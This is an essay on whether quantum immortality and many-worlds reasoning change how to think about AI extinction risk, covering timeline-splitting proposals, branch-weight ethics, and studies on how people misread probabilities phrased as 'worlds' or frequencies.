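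A problem arises if the player is certain of waking. If they are also sure that on waking they should be 93% confident of their guess, they should already be 93% confident. Anyone could then predict a digit of pi by arranging to die if they were wrong, which Miller and Turchin find nonsensical. They reason that believing in quantum immortality should leave the player's confidence at 10%, because the digit is the same in every branch. But the coins do come up heads in some branch, so the player should expect, with 90% confidence, to guess wrongly and be saved by the coins.

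In the AI version, a pessimist sees two ways to survive. There is a 10% chance that they are wrong about the danger, and a 1/128 chance that humanity gets extremely lucky. Whether they are wrong is already settled, while the luck depends on quantum events. By ordinary reasoning, people who survive will probably find that the danger was exaggerated, but a pessimist who believes in quantum immortality should expect to be saved by luck.

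Miller and Turchin list three ways to respond:

- give up on estimating how one will survive, or ignore quantum immortality;
- accept that one can predict the digit of pi;
- suppose that events which help one to survive later can already be showing up now, which they call a "future anthropic shadow".

They think the third deserves serious consideration because the other two are so unsatisfactory.

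### Where the paradox comes from

There is no paradox if the player isn't certain to wake. Their chance of waking is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128, or 10.7%. If they wake, they should be 93.4% confident of their guess, and if they don't, the guess was certainly wrong. Their confidence tonight should therefore be 0.107 × 0.934 + 0.893 × 0, which is 10%. If they wake, it rises to 93% because waking was unlikely and is strong evidence that the guess was right.

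The figure of 90% for the coins comes from following each player separately. Out of ten players, nine guess wrongly, and each of them survives in some branch because of the coins. Turchin calls this a path-dependent view of identity and contrasts it with a state-dependent view, which compares everyone alive at the end. But each of those nine survivors has only 1/128 of a player's weight, while the tenth player survives with full weight. Treating the ten alike is a form of branch counting and, like other forms, disagrees with the frequencies. A commenter pointed out that if people repeated the game many times, outsiders who checked the survivors' guesses would find about 93% were right.

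The choice matters to investors. Miller and Turchin suggest that if the pessimists are right and luck saves humanity, AI will probably become very powerful, and an AI-heavy company such as Microsoft will bring the highest returns. If the pessimists are wrong, it may be because AI reaches human level in only a few areas. Long-term investors make money only if humanity survives, so they should assume survival when choosing shares. But this is also true in a single world, and it supports the 93% figure. Someone who bet on being saved by luck would be preparing for only about 7% of the futures in which they could spend the money.

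The "future anthropic shadow" has a similar flaw. Miller and Turchin discuss the example of a war over Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips. A war would slow AI, so it should be more common among the branches that survive. Suppose war breaks out in branches with 10% of the total weight, and humanity survives in half of that weight but in only a tenth of the rest. The surviving branches then have a total weight of 0.05 + 0.09, or 0.14, and about 36% of that weight is in branches that had a war. Survivors in 2050 would therefore find such a war in their history surprisingly often, but people today should still put its probability at 10%.

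Another commenter compared quantum immortality to a truthful genie who promises a prediction-market trader that they will live forever. The trader should then raise their estimate of a Taiwan war, which requires no unusual theory of probability. The comparison is good, but many-worlds implies only that somebody like the trader survives in some branch. That would be true whether those branches had most of the weight or a billionth of it.

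### The weight left behind

A believer in quantum immortality ought to accept any bet that pays a dollar if a quantum coin lands heads and kills them in their sleep if it lands tails. After one such bet a night for 30 nights, they would be alive in branches with about a billionth of the total weight, and in nearly all the rest their friends would be grieving. When a commenter raised this problem, Turchin agreed that it would be a bad policy to recommend.

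Mallah makes this loss of weight his central objection in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009). He reports that every supporter of quantum suicide he has discussed it with wanted more weight and wrongly thought they wouldn't lose any. He also cites Papineau's argument that if an outcome is valuable because it contains a person's future experiences, an outcome without them must be worth less.

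Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, answered that merging timelines could make up for the lost weight. The idea is roughly that people with different histories can end up in the same state of mind, so one observer's experience belongs to several branches. This doesn't seem to help the player. If two survivors become alike, their combined weight is the sum of what each already had, which doesn't include the weight of the branches in which the player died.

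Another reply compares survival with not owning a fedora. Someone who has never been given a fedora could suppose that they only ever experience branches in which nobody gives them one. Nothing in their past contradicts this, but it would be a silly reason to expect never to get one. Turchin correctly objected that the cases differ, because a person who receives a fedora is still around to notice it. This difference explains why no dead player ever reports losing, but it gives a living player no reason to think the next round is safe.

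### Death by AI need not be sudden

Quantum immortality looks most plausible when death comes at the same instant as the branching, and O'Brien defends it only in such cases. His example is vacuum decay, a possible change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning. If death comes any later than the branching, the person is alive for a while in the doomed branch and can reasonably wonder whether they are in it.

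An AI catastrophe would probably take a while to kill everyone. If the survival weight W is 0.2 and a hostile AI takes a week to kill everyone, branches with 80% of the weight contain people who experience that week, so the claim that nobody experiences the losing branches would be false.

A killing meant to be quick could also go wrong. A commenter warned that quantum immortality might mean surviving each attempt on one's life in a worse condition, perhaps forever. Turchin replied that in the pi game, the branch where all the coins land heads has far more weight than any branch where the killing goes wrong. That is a fair answer for the game, but it doesn't help much with an AI, because nobody has arranged a similar way to survive unharmed.

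Turchin drew an even less cheerful conclusion in a follow-up post of October 2025, *Quantum immortality and AI risk*. He thought the most straightforward application of quantum immortality was that AI kills everyone except the observer, who might survive alone in the ruins or as a hostage kept for experiments or for bargaining with aliens. The observer might also survive with many others whom the AI tortures. Even if quantum immortality were true, we could not infer from it whether humanity survives.

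### What the defenders can still say

O'Brien accepts the Born rule as the answer to what will happen. But an immortalist cares about what their living successors will experience, given that there will be some. O'Brien argues that nobody has proved this concern irrational, because proofs like Wallace's start from a set of possible rewards and don't settle whether oblivion belongs in it.

Carroll answers that many people dread oblivion in itself, and that the branches where they face it are as much a part of their future as the others. O'Brien thinks this is a matter of temperament. But his version of the principle covers only the value a person gets from their own experiences, and he sets aside concern for family and friends. Someone who accepted every step of the argument would still have the usual reasons to want a higher W, because everyone they care about dies in the other branches.

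A separate dispute is whether surviving a very unlikely danger is evidence for many-worlds. Papineau argues that it isn't, because the survivor has learned that they survived, not just that someone did, and this is no more likely on many-worlds than on a theory with one random outcome. O'Brien replies that this requires some hidden essence that makes a survivor one particular person and not another, which Carroll and others deny. O'Brien also thinks Papineau's reasoning would undermine a popular explanation of why the constants of nature allow life, namely that there are many universes and people can exist only in the hospitable ones.

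O'Brien supports his case with a story in which physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors, which have been running for twenty years, should have destroyed everything within minutes. People eventually conclude that they have been surviving through quantum immortality, and they learn to live with it. This conclusion requires extraordinary trust in the physicists' theory. If the chance of surviving any five minutes were one half, the chance of surviving a day would be about 1 in 5 × 10⁸⁶, so anyone with even a tiny doubt about the theory should decide by the next morning that it was wrong. Similarly, people who are still alive decades after advanced AI arrives should mostly conclude that it was less dangerous than the pessimists believed.

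### Splitting the timeline

People who give up on personal immortality may still want humanity to survive somewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum proposal to "split the timeline" was meant to achieve this by settling large decisions with quantum coins. The decisions have to be big enough to change the danger. If a coin only chose the colour of a house, the same AI or pandemic would threaten both branches. One suggestion was to let a quantum coin decide whether the foundation Open Philanthropy invested in the AI company OpenAI. Another was to supply quantum random numbers to websites and cryptocurrency contracts, at a cost of perhaps less than $10 million, in the hope that enough important choices would come to depend on them.

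A commenter gave an example with deliberately ridiculous numbers. A funder is deciding whether to invest in AI. Either investing leads to catastrophe with 98% probability and not investing is perfectly safe, or the reverse, and the funder thinks these are equally likely. The funder could base the decision on something already settled, such as whether a digit of pi they haven't looked up is even, or on a quantum coin toss. The table treats the 98% as a share of the branch weight.

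| | Digit of pi | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of W | 1 or 0.02, equally likely | 0.51 |
| Expected risk of catastrophe | 49% | 49% |
| Credence that at least 40% of worlds survive, by weight | 50% | 100% |
| Credence that at least 40% of worlds perish, by weight | 50% | 100% |

The quantum coin doesn't make anyone safer. It makes a mixture of good and bad branches nearly certain, where otherwise nearly all branches might go well or nearly all might go badly. The commenter compared this to betting $50 on red and $50 on black at roulette instead of $100 on red.

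As the last row shows, the coin also makes it certain that many worlds perish. The commenter concluded that if it is good in itself for some worlds to survive, it is presumably bad in itself for some to be destroyed, and the two may cancel out. (If the 98% describes ignorance of a settled fact, the last row becomes 49% and 98%. The commenter gave 48% and 99%.)

The proposal's author cared mainly about the chance that at least one branch survives. A coin would hardly change that chance, since some branches probably have survivors anyway. Another participant thought that if a decision was uncertain enough to deserve a coin, people in some fairly ordinary branches would already choose each option. The author replied that this became less likely closer to the moment of decision. That reply is somewhat convincing for a decision made in a single meeting, but less so for one that takes shape over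 years.

Flipping the coin also lowers everybody's chance of survival when one option looks better than the other. If the funder is 60% confident that investing is the safe choice, investing gives a 60.8% chance of survival and not investing gives 41.2%. The coin gives the average of the two, 51%, so the funder would give up nearly ten percentage points to guarantee a mixture.

The plan would also be hard to stick to. When the coin lands against investing, the people in that branch still believe that investing is safer. To follow the plan, they must accept a 41% chance of survival instead of 61%, for the sake of a pattern across branches that none of them will see. Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency rules out such plans.

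### When a coin helps in a single world

Choosing at random between two plans can't give a better chance of survival than following the better plan, unless the randomness itself helps. Randomness can help even if no other branches exist.

Choosing at random can help against an opponent who tries to predict the choice. If an inspector can visit only one of a company's two data centres and follows a schedule the company knows, the company can hide a forbidden training run in the other. If the inspector picks at random, with equal odds, the visit has a 50% chance of catching the run, wherever the company hides it. A quantum coin would work, but so would any other method the company can't predict.

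A split can also help people learn. Regulators who don't know whether a safety rule works could apply it to half of the companies, chosen at random. If those companies then had fewer accidents, the rule would be a likely explanation, whereas companies that volunteered might have been more careful to begin with. Nobody can learn from the quantum split in this way, because people in one branch can't find out what happened in the other.

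Trying several approaches in the same world can also be better than dividing them between branches, if everyone can use whichever one succeeds. If two teams pursue different solutions to alignment, each with an independent 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. If a quantum coin assigns one approach to each branch, the chance is 50%. But if each team builds a powerful system and a single failure kills everyone, having both teams in one world lowers the chance of survival to 25%.

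Taking a risk is different from randomising, although people sometimes describe it that way. In another example from the forum, humanity needs 500 units of progress to be saved. A plan with a 1% chance of producing 501 units is then better than one that certainly produces 409, because 409 units save nobody and the risky plan raises the chance of survival from 0% to 1%. This is correct on any interpretation of quantum mechanics, but it depends on a sharp threshold. If 409 units made survival even 2% likely, the safe plan would be better.

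### Does branching multiply value?

*Ethics in Many Worlds* asks whether, under many-worlds, the future becomes more important because it contains more branches. In its toy model, every world becomes ten worlds each day. A person can book five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. By then there will be 10 billion copies of them, who will enjoy 20 billion hours in total, so the later, shorter visit seems far better. By the same arithmetic, an hour in the dentist's chair today is preferable to half an hour in ten days, which would add up to 5 billion hours of discomfort.

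The post also argues that this can affect the choices of people who aren't convinced of many-worlds. Even someone who gives it a 1% chance of being true would expect 200 million hours from the later visit, compared with five from the earlier one.

Carroll answers that a sensible utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce) should count well-being in proportion to the weight of each branch. Otherwise, the best way to do good would be to measure the spins of atoms all day, since each measurement would double the number of happy people without changing anyone's life. With weights, each of the 10 billion copies counts for one ten-billionth, so the later visit is worth two hours, and the person should book the five hours today.

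A remark by Lev Vaidman seems to count against this. He said that he doesn't feel the size of his own branch, and that everything looks equally bright to him however small it is. *Ethics in Many Worlds* asks why an experience should matter less if it feels exactly the same. One commenter replied that weight plays the role that the number of people plays in ordinary ethics, and isn't a property of the experience. A thousand headaches are worse than one, even though each hurts no more than it would alone.

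The post also points out that today's branch has far less weight than yesterday's. This doesn't make people's welfare matter less every day, because only weights relative to a person's own branch matter to their choices. The weights of a branch's successors add up to its own, so branching doesn't change the value of the later visit to the spa.

The commenter who compared weight to the number of people also thought it strange to use weights as probabilities for one's own future but something else for other people's. This is the most persuasive reason, although it depends on accepting the case for treating weights as probabilities. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Hilary Greaves takes seriously the rival view, which she calls egalitarianism, that all of a person's successors are equally real and so perhaps deserve equal care. The difficulty, as Wilberg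 put it in an online exchange, is that someone may care about the number of branches but then has to do without decision theory.

If Carroll is right, a W of 0.2 for eight billion people has the same value as a 20% chance of saving them in a single world. A utilitarian who starts to believe in many-worlds would then have no new reason to work more or less on AI safety.

### Is one surviving branch worth extra?

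The timeline proposal doesn't treat weight as all that matters. It compares the situation to a trolley problem in which the hostages are one's own family. Most people would want to save as many of them as possible, but they might also care a little about making sure at least one lives. On a related view, the existence of a good thing matters more than the number of copies. A perfect duplicate of the *Mona Lisa* would be worth less than the original, and a second surviving humanity might add less than the first.

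Survival in even one branch has some value, since humanity's languages, music and chance to put things right would continue there. But suppose someone values the total weight of the branches with survivors and adds a large bonus if there are any survivors. Some branch very probably has survivors whatever anyone does, so the bonus is almost the same for every option and hardly ever changes the decision.

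Knutzen's *Every History* considers a more extreme form of the problem. If the universe is infinite, every history that the laws of nature allow probably happens somewhere, and nothing anyone does changes the moral quality of the whole. He concludes that principles about promoting value need to apply to some limited part of reality. Many-worlds is less discouraging because, even if every history occurs, the histories have weights, and people who plan by the Born rule can choose acts that give more weight to the good ones.

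To affect decisions, the special worth has to depend on how much weight survives. For example, someone might think that the first tenth of the weight matters more than the last, and measure the value of an outcome by the square root of W. The funder who is 60% confident in investing would then compare these figures:

| Choice | W | Average of √W | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1 (60%) or 0.02 (40%) | 0.66 | 60.8% |
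| Quantum coin | 0.51 | 0.71 | 51% |

This funder would toss the coin. Caution about the outcome across all branches can therefore justify splitting the timeline, but only by accepting a lower chance of survival for the people who split it. With eight billion people, the expected loss is about 780 million lives. It's hard to see how anyone could defend that loss to them by pointing to branches they can't reach.

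### Being careful about the worst branches

A person can also be averse to unequal outcomes across branches. Price thinks people may care how goods are spread over their successors, and he worries that a weighted sum lets many small gains outweigh one person's large loss. He suggests a baseline below which people shouldn't knowingly let any successor fall, at least for the sake of modest advantages to others.

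This rule is attractive when there are a few clearly foreseeable branches. A company that expects its new system to make most branches slightly richer and to kill everyone in 5% of them, by weight, would break it. A company in a single world that took a 5% risk of killing everyone for a slight gain would break it too, and most people would also condemn that.

Applied strictly, though, the baseline rules out every act, because every act has some terrible branches. A person who drives to the shops will kill a pedestrian in some branch, and if they stay home they will have a fatal fall in some branch. In *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023), Tappenden describes futures in which a smartphone turns into something like a salamander. He argues that people rolling a quantum die should ignore such futures because their probability is so low, but he doubts that their actual existence is morally harmless.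 To give any guidance, the baseline has to ignore branches below a certain weight, and then it resembles ordinary rules about acceptable risk.

Weights don't make the worst branches easy to deal with, however, because the weighted average may not exist, as Kent points out in *One world versus many*. He imagines a series of branches whose weights halve and harms triple at each step. The tenth branch has a weight of about 0.001 and a harm of 59,049, so it contributes about 58 to the total. The twentieth contributes about 3,300, and the sum grows without limit.

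For AI, the worrying cases are futures in which a powerful system keeps enormous numbers of people alive and suffering. Someone who thinks such harms have no upper bound may find that a branch with a tiny weight dominates every calculation. The same problem arises in a single world with tiny probabilities, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries. People can avoid it by setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be, whichever interpretation they accept.

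### Is there any comfort in it?

Carroll thinks a person who loses a dollar in one branch has little reason to be pleased that a counterpart in another has won a million, because after the branching they are different people and one's gains don't make up for the other's losses. The same applies to someone in a doomed branch who is told that other branches survived.

But people care about things they'll never experience. Papineau mentions worrying about what will happen to his garden after his death. Similarly, it doesn't seem irrational to be glad that humanity probably goes on somewhere. How glad should depend on the total weight of the branches where it survives, since one half is a great deal of survival and one in a trillion is almost none. A reply in *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* says that outcomes with tiny amplitudes deserve only a tiny amount of attention. Anyone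 who counts the branches where things go better than they do here should also count the ones where they go worse.

Leaving aside the disputed trades with misaligned AIs, nothing people do now can help the branches that have already separated from theirs. But people can affect what share of their own future branches has survivors.

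## Is "one world in five" a clearer way to say "20%"?

Most people who say that humanity survives in one world in five want to convey how confident they are, and have no interest in quantum coins or trades between branches. Turning 20% into a count of worlds might help, because many people find the probability of a one-off event hard to grasp. Nobody seems to have tested this wording, with or without a mention of quantum mechanics, but psychologists' studies of similar wording about rain, violent patients and elections suggest that it is less clear than it looks.

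### A 30% chance of rain

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. They offered three answers:

- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region;
- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time;
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Two thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most popular answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and people most often picked the answer about days as the worst of the three. One Milanese said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

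Gigerenzer and colleagues blame a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage is a percentage of. Forecasters don't state one, so people supply their own. A psychiatrist had the same trouble when he told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

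People who read a chance of rain as a share of the time or area believe that it will certainly rain, and wonder only when or where. Someone who hears "20% of worlds" and concludes that humanity is bound to survive somewhere makes a very similar mistake. The mistake about rain hardly affected people's plans. On average, those who chose the correct answer would take an umbrella on an hour's errand at about a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose area.

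The number of people who misread a rain forecast also depends on how researchers ask. In a 1980 study of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, only 3% chose the answer that the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 3% chose how much of the area would get rain, perhaps because the other answers were longer and more carefully worded. But the psychologist Susan Joslyn described the same two misreadings in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

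Some people got the idea without any help. A young woman in Athens, where newspapers and television didn't report chances of rain, explained the forecast by saying, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." That is very close to how people talk about AI, and it correctly implies that there may be no rain at all. Other interpretations were less useful. A woman in Berlin imagined 100 clouds, 30 of them black, and several people thought three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

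### Do worlds supply the missing class?

Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, explaining that there will be at least a trace of rain on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* gives medical writers similar advice. It recommends "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", but it also accepts "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". A percentage is clear as long as the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

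"One world in five" seems to follow this advice because it names a class, which "20%" does not, but the class is ambiguous. The listener has to guess whether the worlds are possibilities, branches or reruns, and a rerun needs a starting date and a list of what stays fixed. Nobody can look up what happened in the other worlds, whereas a doctor can look up what happened to people with pre-diabetes.

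Instead of worlds, forecasters could count the events to which their methods assign the same probability. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) discusses the 72% chance of winning that the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton. That figure was the share of a computer model's simulations in which she won, which isn't a frequency in the same sense as the results of many coin tosses. But it could still have an objective meaning if events that FiveThirtyEight's methods give a 72% chance happen about 72% of the time.

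Someone who is 20% confident of survival could likewise say that about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely come true. Other people could check this against the forecaster's record. If the claim is true and they have made 50 such predictions, there is a 95% chance that between 5 and 15 of them came true. A good record on elections and company announcements is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction, but it is better evidence than a count of worlds that nobody can observe.

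### Twenty patients out of a hundred

Even when the reference class is clear, a frequency can lead to different decisions than a percentage. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how forensic psychologists and psychiatrists respond to another expert's estimate of a patient's risk of violence. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, reports that 41% of clinicians refused to discharge "Mr. Jones" when the expert put the risk at 20 out of every 100 patients similar to him, compared with 21% when the expert said that patients similar to him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence.

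Both reports mentioned patients similar to Mr. Jones, so a missing reference class can't explain the difference. In follow-up studies, people given the percentage thought of one man who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while people given the frequency imagined the violent patients, such as "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

This doesn't show that the clinicians who heard the frequency understood the risk better. A 20% risk of violence doesn't determine whether to release a patient, and there is no correct amount of fear to feel about it. The clinicians who took part may also have been atypical, since fewer than half of the people contacted replied to any of the three surveys (Slovic and Monahan 2013, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998*).

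*Communicating Violence Risk* reports a further study of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies again made decisions more cautious, but only among those who worked in forensic facilities. A vivid description of the violence had the same effect on that group. General readers may therefore respond to "one world in five" differently from the clinicians in the original study.

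*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested wording closer to "one world in five". It found that the same risk seemed higher as "x in 100", "x in 1000" or "1 in x" than as a percentage, by 11, 13 and 30 percentage points respectively. The usual explanation is that people concentrate on the first number and neglect the second. In an older experiment, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt luckier with more red beans.

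If talk of worlds works in the same way, its effect will depend on which worlds the speaker counts. "Humanity survives in one world in five" encourages people to picture the survivors, and might sound more hopeful than "a 20% chance of survival", while "Humanity dies out in four worlds in five" encourages them to picture the dead. A speaker could reassure or frighten an audience, possibly without meaning to, while giving the same forecast.

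### Elections as simulated outcomes

Some election forecasters present probabilities much as the AI idiom does. They simulate an election thousands of times and report how many simulations each candidate wins. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a website of this kind covering the 2022 elections for governor in 33 American states. Its model produced 20,000 simulated results for each forecast. In late October, the site gave the chances of Kemp, the Republican candidate in Georgia, as "out of 100 possible election outcomes, Kemp wins 73".

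Yang, Cai and colleagues (2024) report in *The Backstory to “Swaying the Public”* that they interviewed 13 people about ten trial designs before launching their election forecast site. Several designs showed 100 dots, with labels explaining that each dot was a simulated election. Seven people still thought a dot could be a vote, three a poll and three a person, and only one mentioned a simulation. Some also confused a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. Only one person worked out how the two were related, while reading a plain text version with no dots.

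"Worlds" may be even easier to misread than the dots, because someone who looks up "many worlds" will find a serious theory in which the worlds exist, while a viewer who asks about the dots will learn that they are only simulations.

The main study followed 1,327 people in 15 states before and after the election. The forecasts strengthened people's emotions, increased their trust in the forecasts and slightly affected their intentions to take part in the election. But the study compared four kinds of chart, not the wordings "73 out of 100 outcomes" and "73%", so it doesn't show which wording people understand better.

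Experiments show that a probability can make an uncertain contest look settled. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. According to an online summary of the paper, people were much more certain who would win a hypothetical race after seeing a chance of winning than after seeing the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. In a close race, for example, a forecast of 52.5% of the vote, give or take 5 points, is equivalent to about an 84% chance of winning.

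People can also repeat a probability correctly and still treat it as a different one. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues note in *In Dice We Trust* (2024) that people tend to push chances of winning towards 0 or 1, so that 71% becomes a sure thing. In their three experiments, 498 people saw forecasts for ten imaginary presidential elections, and some of the forecasts turned out "wrong". Participants kept the most trust in forecasts shown as text summaries or dot charts, though readers can trust a forecast without understanding it.

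A listener who treats a 20% chance of survival as close to 0 will take it to mean that humanity is doomed. Saying "one world in five" might help, because someone who pictures five worlds will find it hard to forget the one with survivors.

### Surveys about AI

Recent surveys about AI catastrophe ask for probabilities but don't test how people understand them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question, giving an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

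The people who chose to attend the Harvard event were probably more worried than most, but they also picked from ranges such as 40–60%, while the researchers could write any number. Slovic and colleagues had found that clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale made finer distinctions among small probabilities. So some of the gap between 5% and 50% could be due to the answer format.

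*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines why Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun puts it at practically zero. It finds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. This may help explain the experts' estimates, but not how the public interprets them.

Researchers could test this idiom inexpensively with three groups. They could tell the first that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving advanced AI, the second that it survives in one world in five, and the third that it survives in one possible future in five. They could then ask all three whether some people are certain to survive somewhere, and how much they would give up to improve the odds.

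### What the idiom does well

The idiom is better for thinking than for reporting a number. It prompts people to describe the good and bad worlds, which someone who says "20%" may never do, and this leads to questions such as "in worlds where alignment is hard, what helps?"

Suppose a forecaster has 70% credence that alignment is hard and 30% that it is easy, and puts the chance of survival at 5% if it is hard and 55% if it is easy. Their overall credence in survival is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 20%. They are choosing between two projects. Better safety tests would add three percentage points to the chance of survival if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. An international agreement to slow down would add three points if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy. The tests would therefore raise the overall chance by 0.9 points and the agreement by 2.1, which the forecaster couldn't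 have worked out from the 20% alone.

An ordinary "if" would work in place of "worlds where", and "scenario" is a good substitute for "world". But "worlds where" is short and reminds people that the other cases remain possible.

Concrete scenarios can also persuade people for bad reasons. Slovic, Peters and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which warnings worked better as vivid stories than as frequencies, and a vivid story about a surviving world may still be unlikely. Asking what surviving worlds have in common can mislead too. Treaties may be more common in those worlds because governments that trust one another both sign treaties and avoid reckless races. A treaty between governments that don't trust one another might then achieve much less.

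### Three sentences rewritten

For most purposes, "I'm 20% confident that humanity will survive advanced AI" is enough, as long as the speaker also says what counts as survival. People who want to talk about branches should state their credence, their view of the survival weight W, and the branch point. The numbers below are invented.

| The idiom | The same claim in full |
|---|---|
| "We survive in 20% of worlds." | "I'm 20% confident that humanity will survive. I think there is a 75% chance that W, measured from today, is about 0.04, and a 25% chance that it is about 0.68." |
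| "There are still timelines where we make it." | "I'm 1% confident that humanity will survive. I'm almost certain that W, measured from today, is above zero, but I think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.02." |
| "In most worlds with a treaty, we survive." | "If governments sign the treaty, I'll be 60% confident that humanity will survive. I think W, measured from the day they sign, would be either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability." |

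The longer versions show what the idiom hides. The speaker who says that there are still timelines where humanity survives sounds hopeful, but is 99% confident of extinction. The speaker who says "most worlds with a treaty" is only 50% confident that most of the branches after a treaty, by weight, would have survivors.

The branch point matters most in the sentence about the treaty. Suppose the speaker gives governments a 25% chance of signing, and humanity a 10% chance of surviving if they don't. The speaker's current credence in survival is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 22.5%. A listener who remembers only "we survive in most worlds" will be far more optimistic than the speaker.
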